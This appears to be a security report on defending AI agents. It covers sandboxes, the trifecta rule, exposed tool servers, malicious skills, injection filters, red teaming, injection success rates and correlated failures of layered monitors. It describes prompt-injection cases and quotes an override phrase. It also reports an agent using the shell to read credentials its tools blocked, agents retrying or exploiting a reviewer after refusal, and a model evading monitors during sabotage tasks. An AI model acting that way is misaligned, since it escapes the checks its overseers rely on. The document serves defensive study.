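A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact. Limits on individual tools are a poor substitute for a sandbox when an agent can run commands, as an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity showed in November 2025. The file-reading tools would not open a file of cloud credentials, so the model used the command line to print it. That command would have failed in a sandbox that did not contain the file. Willison advises that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to test accounts with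 strict spending limits.

Someone still has to decide what each sandbox permits. *AgentBound* (2025) describes software that generates a list of the capabilities a tool server needs, such as network access or running commands. For 48 servers and 17 possible capabilities, the generated lists matched human-written ones on 787 of 816 entries. This result is encouraging, though many of the entries were probably easy, since few tool servers need a camera or text messages. The worst list lacked four capabilities, which would probably have stopped that server from working properly.

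Sandboxes can have flaws, and agents have already left test environments that were supposed to contain them. A sandbox that holds no valuable credentials is a safer choice than one that relies entirely on isolation.

The software around models needs patching like any other software. Censys (2026), in a preview of its annual internet report, singles out Langflow, a program for building agents, and LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to different model providers. Langflow had accumulated 18 published vulnerabilities since 2024, and the US government lists four of them as exploited by attackers. Attackers were also exploiting a LiteLLM flaw that they could use without logging in. Breaking into that gateway can expose a company's keys for every model provider it uses. The Essential Eight's 48-hour deadline for patching critical flaws in online services suits both programs. Neither usually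 needs to be reachable from the whole internet.

### The rule against combining three elements

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can put instructions in the content that make the agent collect the data and send it out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widened private data to include sensitive systems, and external communication to include changing state. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three in a session unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check. Parkinson and colleagues' permission budget forbids the same combination.

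Meta's example is an agent that manages someone's inbox. A spam email tells it to gather the owner's private messages and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one element breaks the attack:

| Element removed | Change to the agent | What this prevents | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders | The spam never reaches the model | Write from a trusted sender's hijacked account |
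| Sensitive data and systems | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | The agent has no private messages to steal | Make it send spam |
| Sending or changing things | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The stolen messages do not reach the attacker | Distort the summary its owner reads |

The customer support agent had all three elements, because it read tickets, had access to accounts and could change email addresses. It needs tickets and account data to do its job, but it doesn't need to change anything to find out why a customer paid twice. The company could therefore give it read-only tools for such questions, stop it from sending messages out, and have staff make any corrections.

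Meta also allows an agent to switch between combinations during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. An injection from a web page would still be in the context window, but the agent could not send the files out, provided that the company had blocked every outbound channel.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomes the rule because it covers harmful actions as well as theft. Soon afterwards, posting on a forum as simonw, Willison also objected that untrusted input combined with the ability to change things can be harmful even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and edits a public website could deface the site. Meta's diagram had labelled that combination "safe", and Meta changed the wording.

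The rule also doesn't prevent an agent from deleting the wrong file by mistake, and Meta says it does not replace least privilege. It applies to one session at a time, so memory can undermine it. If an agent saves a note from a malicious web page and loads it the next day alongside company data, the new session contains untrusted input even if nobody has browsed the web in it.

The rule allows human approval as a substitute for removing an element, but approval can be very weak. Willison reports a study, published by Anthropic, in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and one of its permission requests was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative, but the refusal rate is low enough to make approval a poor last defence for an agent that often requests permission.

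### How much is exposed?

Several surveys have measured how far organisations and individuals are from having a small attack surface. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) looked for computers running Ollama. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether tool servers required a login. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined agent skills, the packages of instructions and code that *SkillScope* also covers.

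| Survey | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries | Repeated scans over 293 days | Over 48% advertised the ability to call tools |
| Censys | 12,520 MCP services, April 2026 | Sorted services by the names of their tools, without running any | 1,056 offered database access and 687 offered control of a computer |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live MCP servers, from 28,715 candidates | Sent each candidate an MCP greeting | 40.55% required no authentication |
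| Padilla | 414 MCP servers, July 2026 | Tested live servers for security flaws | 91.8% lacked OAuth |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 skills from two marketplaces | A model read each package, and a sandbox ran it | Half could run commands and 13% could reach credentials |
| *SkillScope* | 68,312 skills | Looked for unnecessary actions, then tested the suspected cases | 6,590 had confirmed excess privilege |

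Padilla's 91.8% includes servers that use other forms of login, such as a fixed key. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credentials at all, there were 106 out of 464 (23%). That is well below Zhou and colleagues' 41%, perhaps because the two studies searched in different places.

An open server may also contain nothing of value. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the unprotected servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. But one, which a company had meant to keep internal, let anyone query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. Censys found a server that appeared to publish a company's secret keys, but concluded that it was probably a fake, set up as a test or a honeypot to attract attackers. The SentinelLABS total is cumulative, and 36% of its hosts appeared only once. About 23,000 persistent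 hosts produced most of the activity.

Even so, exposure is growing. Censys counted over 294,000 internet addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools in 2026, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Attackers are also looking for these tools. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) examined 14 days of logs from one small web server that ran no AI and found someone systematically searching it for MCP servers, model servers and the configuration files of AI assistants.

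### Look-alike tools and altered models

Every outside tool or skill brings its author's decisions into the deployment, and some authors are attackers. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a report that attackers planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, about a fifth of that marketplace. It also describes "DeepSeek-Claw", a skill that tricked developers and agents into running harmful installation steps.

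Other estimates are much lower. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a collection of 98,380, but ran only the 4,287 that had already looked suspicious. The rates also vary because attackers work in bursts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced most to a few large campaigns, usually with familiar aims such as stealing credentials.

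Popularity is weak evidence that a skill is safe. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), attackers used automated accounts to inflate downloads and reviews, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category. The marketplace accepted uploads from any account more than a week old. Taking a skill off the marketplace does not remove installed copies, so a company needs its own list of which skills it uses and where. The agencies recommend a registry of trusted components and a software bill of materials, which lists the parts of a product.

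Scanning for malicious intent would also miss many risky skills. Pandey and colleagues flagged about one skill in twenty as a threat but judged that a quarter created serious exposure. Developers can list the tools a skill uses, but in at least one major agent this only removes confirmation prompts and does not stop the skill from using other tools. Only 770 of 6,061 skills with readable declarations listed any tools, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. A model made most of these judgements, and the sample left out both the most popular skills and the unused ones. The percentages therefore do not describe whole marketplaces, but they are still a good reason to inspect a skill's package instead of relying on its declaration.

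Attackers can also tamper with models, and this is harder to detect because a model file consists mostly of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Someone could retrain a copy to behave normally until it encounters a chosen phrase, then publish it under a familiar name. Some older file formats can also run code when loaded, which a company can avoid by accepting only formats that store numbers but not code.

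Comparing a file's hash with the one its developer published shows whether the copy is identical to the original, but not whether the original was sound. The check also doesn't work for a version that someone else has compressed to run on a smaller computer, because compression produces a different file. Such versions are common. In the SentinelLABS survey, 72% of the formats observed were compressed to four bits per number. A company can avoid this problem by taking compressed versions only from the original developer, or by making its own.

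### Self-hosting or a provider's service?

A company can run a downloadable model on its own computers or send requests to a provider. Self-hosting keeps prompts and documents away from the provider and lets the company decide when the model changes. A self-hosted model can also run without an internet connection.

In exchange, the company has to secure the server. Ollama accepts connections only from its own computer by default, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. Strangers could then use the hardware at the owner's expense, or question the model about any documents it can search. SentinelLABS notes that large providers have rate limits and teams that look for abuse, while a self-hosted model has only the monitoring its owner sets up. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends keeping model servers reachable only from their own machine where possible,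 and requiring a login or a private network for any remote access.

A company that uses a model hosted by a provider has no model server to patch, and the provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did with Claude's web tool. Willison found that vendors promptly fixed almost all the data leaks reported in their own products, but vendors cannot fix a dangerous combination of tools assembled by a customer. The company also has to protect its provider key and allow traffic to the provider's servers, which is the route PromptArmor used to get files out of Claude Cowork.

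Neither self-hosting a model nor using a provider prevents prompt injection. A self-hosted assistant that reads suppliers' invoices, searches company records and sends email has the same three elements as one that uses a provider. A provider's service will probably leave less exposed if a company has no staff to patch and monitor a server. Self-hosting has a clear advantage for work such as summarising confidential files, where the model can do the whole job offline.

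## What do AI-specific controls add, and how well do they hold?

Removing tools and closing exits doesn't make the model harder to fool. AI-specific controls are safeguards needed because a system contains a trained model, and they act on the model and on the text that goes in and out of it. Organisations need them because many attacks on AI break no access rule. A supplier can do harm through the invoices it is allowed to send, a customer by rating a support agent's replies, and a subscriber by asking a model as many questions as the subscription allows.

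### Lists of threats

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025), a taxonomy of attacks on trained models, is mainly useful for giving developers and auditors a shared vocabulary, including terms such as "poisoning". It classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, publishes a list of ten risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection at the top. The list helps developers decide what to fix first. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems and helps security teams work out what an intruder might try next.

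The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a more useful guide to dealing with these threats. Its 13 voluntary principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data. The government wrote it as the starting point for a global standard, which ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published as TS 104 223.

The UK government argues that AI needs its own code of practice because it differs from other software, and names data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the differences. But it also tells readers to treat the code as an addendum to its code for ordinary software, so its approach is closer to the six agencies' advice to secure AI within existing frameworks than this argument suggests. Even guidance written for AI relies on older security principles once a model can act. The UK code applies least privilege by requiring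 that an AI system get permissions on other systems only as its function requires, and the excessive agency entry in OWASP's list covers much the same ground.

### Checks on training data

Suppose a company retrains its support model every month on the conversations that customers rated highly. Someone opens 200 accounts and rates highly every reply that offers a refund without asking for a receipt. After a few months, the model offers such refunds more readily. This is data poisoning, and no access check would catch it, because every customer is allowed to rate replies.

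The company could look for clusters of similar ratings from new accounts, limit how much any group of accounts contributes, and test the retrained model on a fixed set of refund requests before it replaces the old one. The UK government requires such checks on data and inputs, and wants developers to repeat them whenever they revise a model based on user feedback.

Data from the public web is harder to check because there is so much of it. Developers who use it must document where it came from and how they used it, and should record at least the address of each page and when they collected it. According to the code, they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so the records are mostly useful for cleaning up afterwards. If a researcher reports that someone tampered with a group of web pages in March, the developer can check whether it collected those pages that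 month.

Deleting the pages from the dataset does not remove their effect on a model already trained on them. The developer has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, which is a good reason to follow the code's advice on being able to restore a "known good state".

Most organisations never see their model's training data. The UK government asks them to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. These tests can show that a model is generally worse than advertised, but they are unlikely to detect one that misbehaves only after a phrase the attacker chose, because the testers would not know to include that phrase.

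### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is still learning. An attacking program writes an injection and hides it in content such as a web page, and the model then does a task that requires reading the page. Training rewards the model for finishing the task while ignoring the injection and penalises it for obeying the injection. The attacker then tries a new injection. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red while trying to preserve the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks. Without that second aim, the model could learn to resist injections by ignoring documents altogether.

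A model trained against one attacker may learn to resist only that attacker's methods. OpenAI therefore took half of its test jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, from an attacker it had kept out of training.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, so that the system prompt takes precedence over the user, and the user over a document. This is meant to stop authorised users, such as employees or customers, from talking an assistant out of its rules. Astra withstood 99.99% of OpenAI's tests of this kind.

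A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, need their own protection because someone who steals them can run the model without its developer's filters, rate limits or logs. OpenAI uses ordinary access control for Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. It encrypts them and has tightened access to them.

Access control does not help against customers who copy a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the replies, because the provider has authorised those questions. The UK government suggests limiting how fast each customer can query the model. This slows down a single account but does less against someone who spreads the questions over hundreds of accounts.

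### Filters on inputs

An injection filter is usually a smaller model that reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain instructions aimed at the assistant. If the likelihood is high enough, the software removes the text or stops the task. A login check can't detect such instructions. The invoice with the line in tiny white type, for example, came from the supplier's real email account.

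Filters that look for known phrases are the weakest kind. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) that there are endless ways to reword "ignore previous instructions". Filters built on a model cope better with rewording, but PIGuard's results against rewritten attacks showed that they have limits too.

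Injection filters also stop harmless text, which can be the larger problem. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails a day, five of which contain an injection. A filter that catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails will stop four or five attacks and about 100 legitimate emails. Whoever checks the flagged emails will find more than 20 false alarms for every real attack, and will probably stop reading them carefully.

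Developers face the same trade-off with filters for harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin against cyber security jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positives.

Another method is to mark outside text so that the model can recognise it as data, for instance by putting it between delimiters such as tags. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injections harder. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan criticise this approach in their essay *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, which Willison (2025) quotes: "Delimiter? Attackers include delimiters." They similarly object to ranked instructions because an attacker can claim a high rank. Software can delete counterfeit tags before the model reads them, but whether the model treats text between the genuine tags as data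 still depends on its training.

### Checks on outputs

Output validation means having ordinary software check the model's output before anything uses it. When the office assistant extracts an invoice number, the software can reject a 40-word reply, but it can't detect that a correctly formatted number belongs to a rival's invoice. Validation matters most when the output goes straight into other software, because a reply may contain a link that a browser will open or a command that a database will run. OWASP lists this risk as improper output handling.

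Leak detection searches outgoing text for sensitive content such as secret keys, card numbers or passages from the system prompt. An agent allowed to read customer records and send email can email a record to the wrong person without exceeding its permissions. Detection works quite well on data with a fixed format but badly on disguised data. It would probably have missed Ayush Paul's attack on Claude's memories, in which each web request followed an ordinary link and only the order of the requests revealed the user's name.

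Private information can also leak from the training data. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs some of the data from the model's answers. If a hospital trains a model on patient records, the access rules on its records system do not carry over to the model's weights, so anyone who can question the model may learn something about the patients. The UK government recommends that developers and operators include both attacks when they analyse threats, and that developers evaluate outputs to make sure users cannot reconstruct non-public training data.

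A second model can also review an agent's actions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a feature called Auto-review uses another model to judge certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If the reviewer blocks a command, it instructs the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI tested how agents react just after a refusal. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying much the same command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra made no such attempts.

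OpenAI also monitors Astra's tool use for signs that the model is acting outside its instructions. These monitors address harm that begins with the agent, which injection filters are not designed to detect. They are far from reliable. When OpenAI tested Astra by telling it to evade the company's internal monitors, the model sometimes succeeded during sabotage tasks. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

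### Red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its faults before someone else does. Testers have to try unexpectedly phrased requests on the model to learn how it will respond, because a review of permissions shows only what an agent is allowed to do. The UK government requires security testing before release and recommends independent testers with skills relevant to the system.

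SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with the outside classifiers disabled, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. GPT-6 Astra had refused them under the same conditions. Ordinary use would not have revealed this fault. SecureBio, which assesses whether AI could help people misuse biology, found it by testing versions with different safeguards switched off, after getting access to the model on 26 October, about three weeks before its public release. When SecureBio reported the fault, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

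The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Anyone who tested only the finished product would have concluded that both the model and the classifiers were working, when the classifiers provided nearly all the protection.

A red team can prove that a fault exists but not that none remain. OpenAI likewise says that finding no failures in its own tests does not establish that a model will be reliable elsewhere.

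### How often do injections still succeed?

In 2025, how well AI-specific controls held depended heavily on whether attackers tailored their attacks to the target. That January, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest standard attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, while a new attack written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to their target can beat many published defences.

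Developers have since started to report how often attacks succeed when an attacker keeps trying. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that a single attempt against one kind of agent succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would reach a 78.6% success rate by about the eighth try. It took 200 tries, which suggests that some tasks are much easier to hijack than others. An attacker who fails ten times on a task that is hard to hijack will probably keep failing, but a company whose agent does an easily hijacked task is at more risk than the average implies.

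The figures have improved a lot since February:

| Model and date | Test | Attempts | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model of February 2026 | One kind of agent, no extra safeguards | 1, then 200 | 17.8%, then 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% (Claude Opus 4.8: 2.09%) | Digital Applied |
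| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's automated indirect injections | Average per query | 0.21% (previously 3.77%) | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 1,810 attacks chosen by Gray Swan, with safeguards on | Up to 15 per scenario | 8.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0%) | OpenAI |

The figures for Claude Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed Anthropic's system card. The same June release included Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic said had the best result so far on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them. Resisting instructions hidden in third-party text is evidently a separate skill from refusing a harmful user. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every injection test, without the safeguards the company adds in production. But Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5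 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested.

These numbers cannot be used to rank the companies, because the attacks, tasks and counting methods all differ. For example, Astra's 0.21% is an average over single queries, while its 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, using attacks that Gray Swan selected from its 2026 competitions. The 8.5% figure is more useful to a company deciding what to connect to an agent, since real attackers can usually send more than one email.

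Resistance to prompt injection also depends on how the injection reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that injections typed directly into a chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but those that arrived through tools and outside content worked more often. These indirect injections are the harder problem for agents, which read far more text from third parties than from their users.

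Unfamiliar tests can also produce much worse results than familiar ones. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in which they could find a message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, but it is about twice the rate at which Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against the same model in 15 attempts. Someone will presumably devise a test on which Astra performs as badly.

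### Can prompt injection be fixed as SQL injection was?

Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as the name on a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the data separately. Many security professionals therefore assume that prompt injection will eventually have a similar fix, and David C considers that assumption dangerous.

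A database distinguishes instructions, which its engine carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. The fix for SQL injection enforces that distinction for every possible input. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such distinction, so training, filters and markers are all attempts to add one. David C therefore concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

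On this view a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the mail server check the rights of the person behind each request, but they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit its effects. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

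Most of the practical advice is about design. A developer should assume that anyone who controls the text a model reads can also control its tools, and should set limits in ordinary software. David C likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that has just opened a supplier's invoice could then look up when the supplier will be paid, which the supplier is entitled to know, but could not open the finance director's messages. The rule is simple, but it would make an assistant that reads mail from strangers nearly useless for anything except summarising it.

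Logs also help. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be an attack in its early stages.

AI developers have responded to prompt injection in two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have trained their models to fail less often. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, which enforces the missing boundary between instructions and data outside the model. David C counts their paper among the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design. CaMeL is about as close as anyone has come to the fix databases have for SQL injection, but it works only where a model can write the plan in advance.

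David C's argument shows that a language model's design offers no guarantee against injection, but not how rare successful injections can become, because a model can learn a distinction that its design does not enforce. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% between two OpenAI models suggests that models are learning it, and most of the progress came after the NCSC published David C's piece.

Still, a guarantee matters more against attackers than against accidents, because attackers can search for an input that works and then use it everywhere. A database protection that failed on one input in 500 would therefore be nearly useless, and Astra's 0.21% is roughly that rate. It may be acceptable for an assistant that can only summarise invoices, where a successful injection produces a wrong summary, but not as the only protection on an agent that pays them.

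People have known about SQL injection for nearly 30 years, but attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites and few of them had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies are repeating this by adding generative AI to most of their applications before they understand prompt injection, and this time there may be no complete fix.

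### Which principle covers what each control misses?

| Threat | AI-specific control | What the control can miss | General principle that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Records of where data came from, and checks for unusual patterns | Poison that looks like ordinary data | Defence in depth: keep an earlier model to return to, and limit refunds in the payment software |
| Stolen weights | Encrypted checkpoints | An insider with a valid key | Least privilege: let few people and programs read the weights, and only when they need to |
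| Copying a model through its answers | Limits on how fast customers can query it | Questions spread over many accounts | Zero trust: keep re-evaluating accounts after they log in |
| Users who talk a model out of its rules | Training to put the system prompt first | A new way of phrasing the request | Least privilege: the agent can do nothing that the user may not do |
| Indirect prompt injection | Adversarial training, markers and filters | Attacks that adapt to the defence | Least privilege and a reduced attack surface: remove private data, untrusted text or the means of sending data out |
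| Private data in answers | Leak detection | Data that someone has reworded or encoded | Reduced attack surface: keep secrets out of the model's reach and close unneeded exits |
| Harmful output passed to other software | Output validation | A wrong value in the right format | Zero trust: the receiving system checks each request for itself |
| An agent that exceeds its task | Training, and a second model that reviews its actions | Actions that look routine, or that evade the reviewer | Least privilege: withhold the permission, and run the agent in a sandbox |
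| Faults nobody has noticed | Red teaming | Attacks the testers did not try | Defence in depth: have another safeguard behind the one that fails |

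## How do the layers of defence in depth work together, and when do they fail together?

Every safeguard for an AI deployment misses some attacks, so the usual advice is to use several. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend overlapping controls wherever information enters or leaves an agent, including user inputs, tool calls and the model itself. How much an extra layer helps depends on how often it stops the attacks that got past the others.

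### A referral with a hidden instruction

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant reads referrals emailed by family doctors, looks up patient records and books appointments. It can also email a patient's results to a clinic. A referral arrives for a man with knee pain. It contains an instruction, hidden in white type below the doctor's signature, to collect the records of 200 other patients and email them to an outside address. Six layers of defence are in place to prevent this leak.

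| Layer | What should happen | What could go wrong | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | It flags the email before the assistant reads it | The attacker has worded the instruction like a routine audit request | Prevents |
| Permissions | The assistant can open single records but cannot export the database | It needs access to any patient's record, because a referral could concern anyone | Prevents |
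| Request check | The policy engine refuses records of patients the referral does not concern | The engine accepts any patient number in the referral, and the attacker has listed 200 | Prevents |
| Outgoing-connection limit | The mail server sends only to registered clinics | The attacker controls a registered clinic's mailbox | Prevents |
| Human approval | A clerk sees 200 attached records and refuses | The clerk has approved 80 messages that morning and clicks again | Prevents and detects |
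| Log review | An analyst notices 200 lookups for one referral | Nobody looks until the next day | Detects and aids recovery |

Any one of the first five layers can stop the leak. Reviewing the logs cannot get the records back, but the hospital can learn from them which patients to warn and which credential to cancel. Backups would not help with the leak either, but they would let the hospital restore the week's appointments if the assistant had followed an instruction in the hidden text to cancel them.

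Layers that prevent attacks should also report what they block, since a refused lookup may be the first of several attempts.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two of the hospital's layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack that gets past one layer still has a 10% chance of getting past the other, so 1% of attacks get past both.

Real layers often miss the same attacks. The correlation r measures this, from 0 for independent layers to 1 for layers that miss exactly the same ones. If each layer misses a share p of attacks, the share that both miss is

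p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, that is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. If a share m of attacks gets past both layers and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − m)¹⁰⁰.

| Correlation r | Attacks both layers miss | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | About 63% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | Over 99% |
| 1 | 10% | Over 99.9% |

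An independent second layer therefore cuts the miss rate by 90%, while one with a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by slightly less than half. Even two independent layers will probably let through at least one of 100 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, as the tests of repeated injections showed, and an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that the hospital ignores the attacks it blocks. With independent layers, an attacker needs 100 referrals on average to succeed once, which gives the hospital many chances to notice. At r = 0.5, the attacker needs about 18 on average.

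### Why AI layers miss the same attacks

One reason the layers can fail together is that the filter and the assistant both read the referral. The attacker can add a line to it for the filter, perhaps claiming that the hospital's security team has already checked the message. If another model reviews the assistant's actions and also reads the referral, the same passage may mislead all three.

Models may also share weaknesses because developers train them on much of the same public text and often build a monitor from the same model as the agent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models picked the same wrong answer more often,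 even when they came from different companies. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

Choosing a monitor from another company seems an obvious remedy, but it helps surprisingly little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairs drawn from 15 open models would accept the same false statements. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method of doing so, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose slightly. The reason is in the general formula, for layers that miss different shares p₁ and p₂:

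p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

A less similar model can make enough extra mistakes to cancel the benefit of its lower correlation. The formula also applies to injections, but the percentages do not, because they come from statements of fact rather than attacks.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that milder wording weakened both the model's refusals and the monitors. When harmful requests were reworded to sound milder without changing their aim, the model answered more of them and all seven monitors flagged fewer. Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed requests together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were mild, the best single monitor missed 153 and all seven combined missed 184. The combination missed more because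 Karne held the overall false alarm rate at 1%, so each monitor had to be less sensitive.

Developers can reduce the overlap by giving each layer different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. Text in a web page therefore cannot reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence the reviewer's decisions.

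In the hospital, such a reviewer would see a clerk's request to process the morning's referrals, followed by an attempt to email 200 records. It could flag the email as suspicious without reading the referral, but it could not tell whether a single patient number came from the doctor's letter or the white type. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in its own design. Its reviewer still missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

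### Combining different kinds of safeguard

The best evidence on layered safeguards for agents comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). Yang tested several safeguards on the same 560 harmful actions, such as deleting a production database, and recorded which actions each safeguard let through. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The others were AI judges, which are general-purpose models asked whether to allow the action.

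Two of the judges, both versions of Claude, each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge. But the rules combined with one of these judges missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what we would expect if their errors were independent.

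Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(average single miss rate)

The average is a geometric mean, so for two layers it is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The two Claude judges were equivalent to about 1.3 layers, and the rules combined with a judge were equivalent to about 2.1. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek overlapped with the other judges about as much as the Claude models did with each other.

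How well a layer performs alone can therefore be a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. When Yang extended the fixed rules to cover more cloud services, the rules caught noticeably more harmful actions on their own, but none that a set of three judges had missed.

These results don't show that simple rules are enough. The standard rules missed 53% of harmful actions involving cloud accounts and similar services, which they weren't written to cover. On another team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and the advantage of mixing rules with judges was smaller. Nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the layers, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

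Other experiments support mixing different kinds of defence. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of 13 defences against indirect injection. Pairs that only altered or filtered text let through 7.1% of attacks on average, compared with 1.7% for pairs that also restricted the agent's tools or checked its actions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a fixed filter on outputs stopped every leak of planted secrets in 15,000 attacks. Combining several defences that relied on the model did not prevent leaks, although the worst leak was much less severe than with any one of them alone.

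The hospital could use a fixed filter to block any email that contains more than one patient number. Nothing written in a referral can change that rule, but the filter, like leak detection, can miss disguised data.

The agencies recommend having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Yang's results suggest that three approving agents built on similar models provide far less protection than three independent layers would. Replacing one of the agents with a fixed rule would be better.

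### Human approval and approval fatigue

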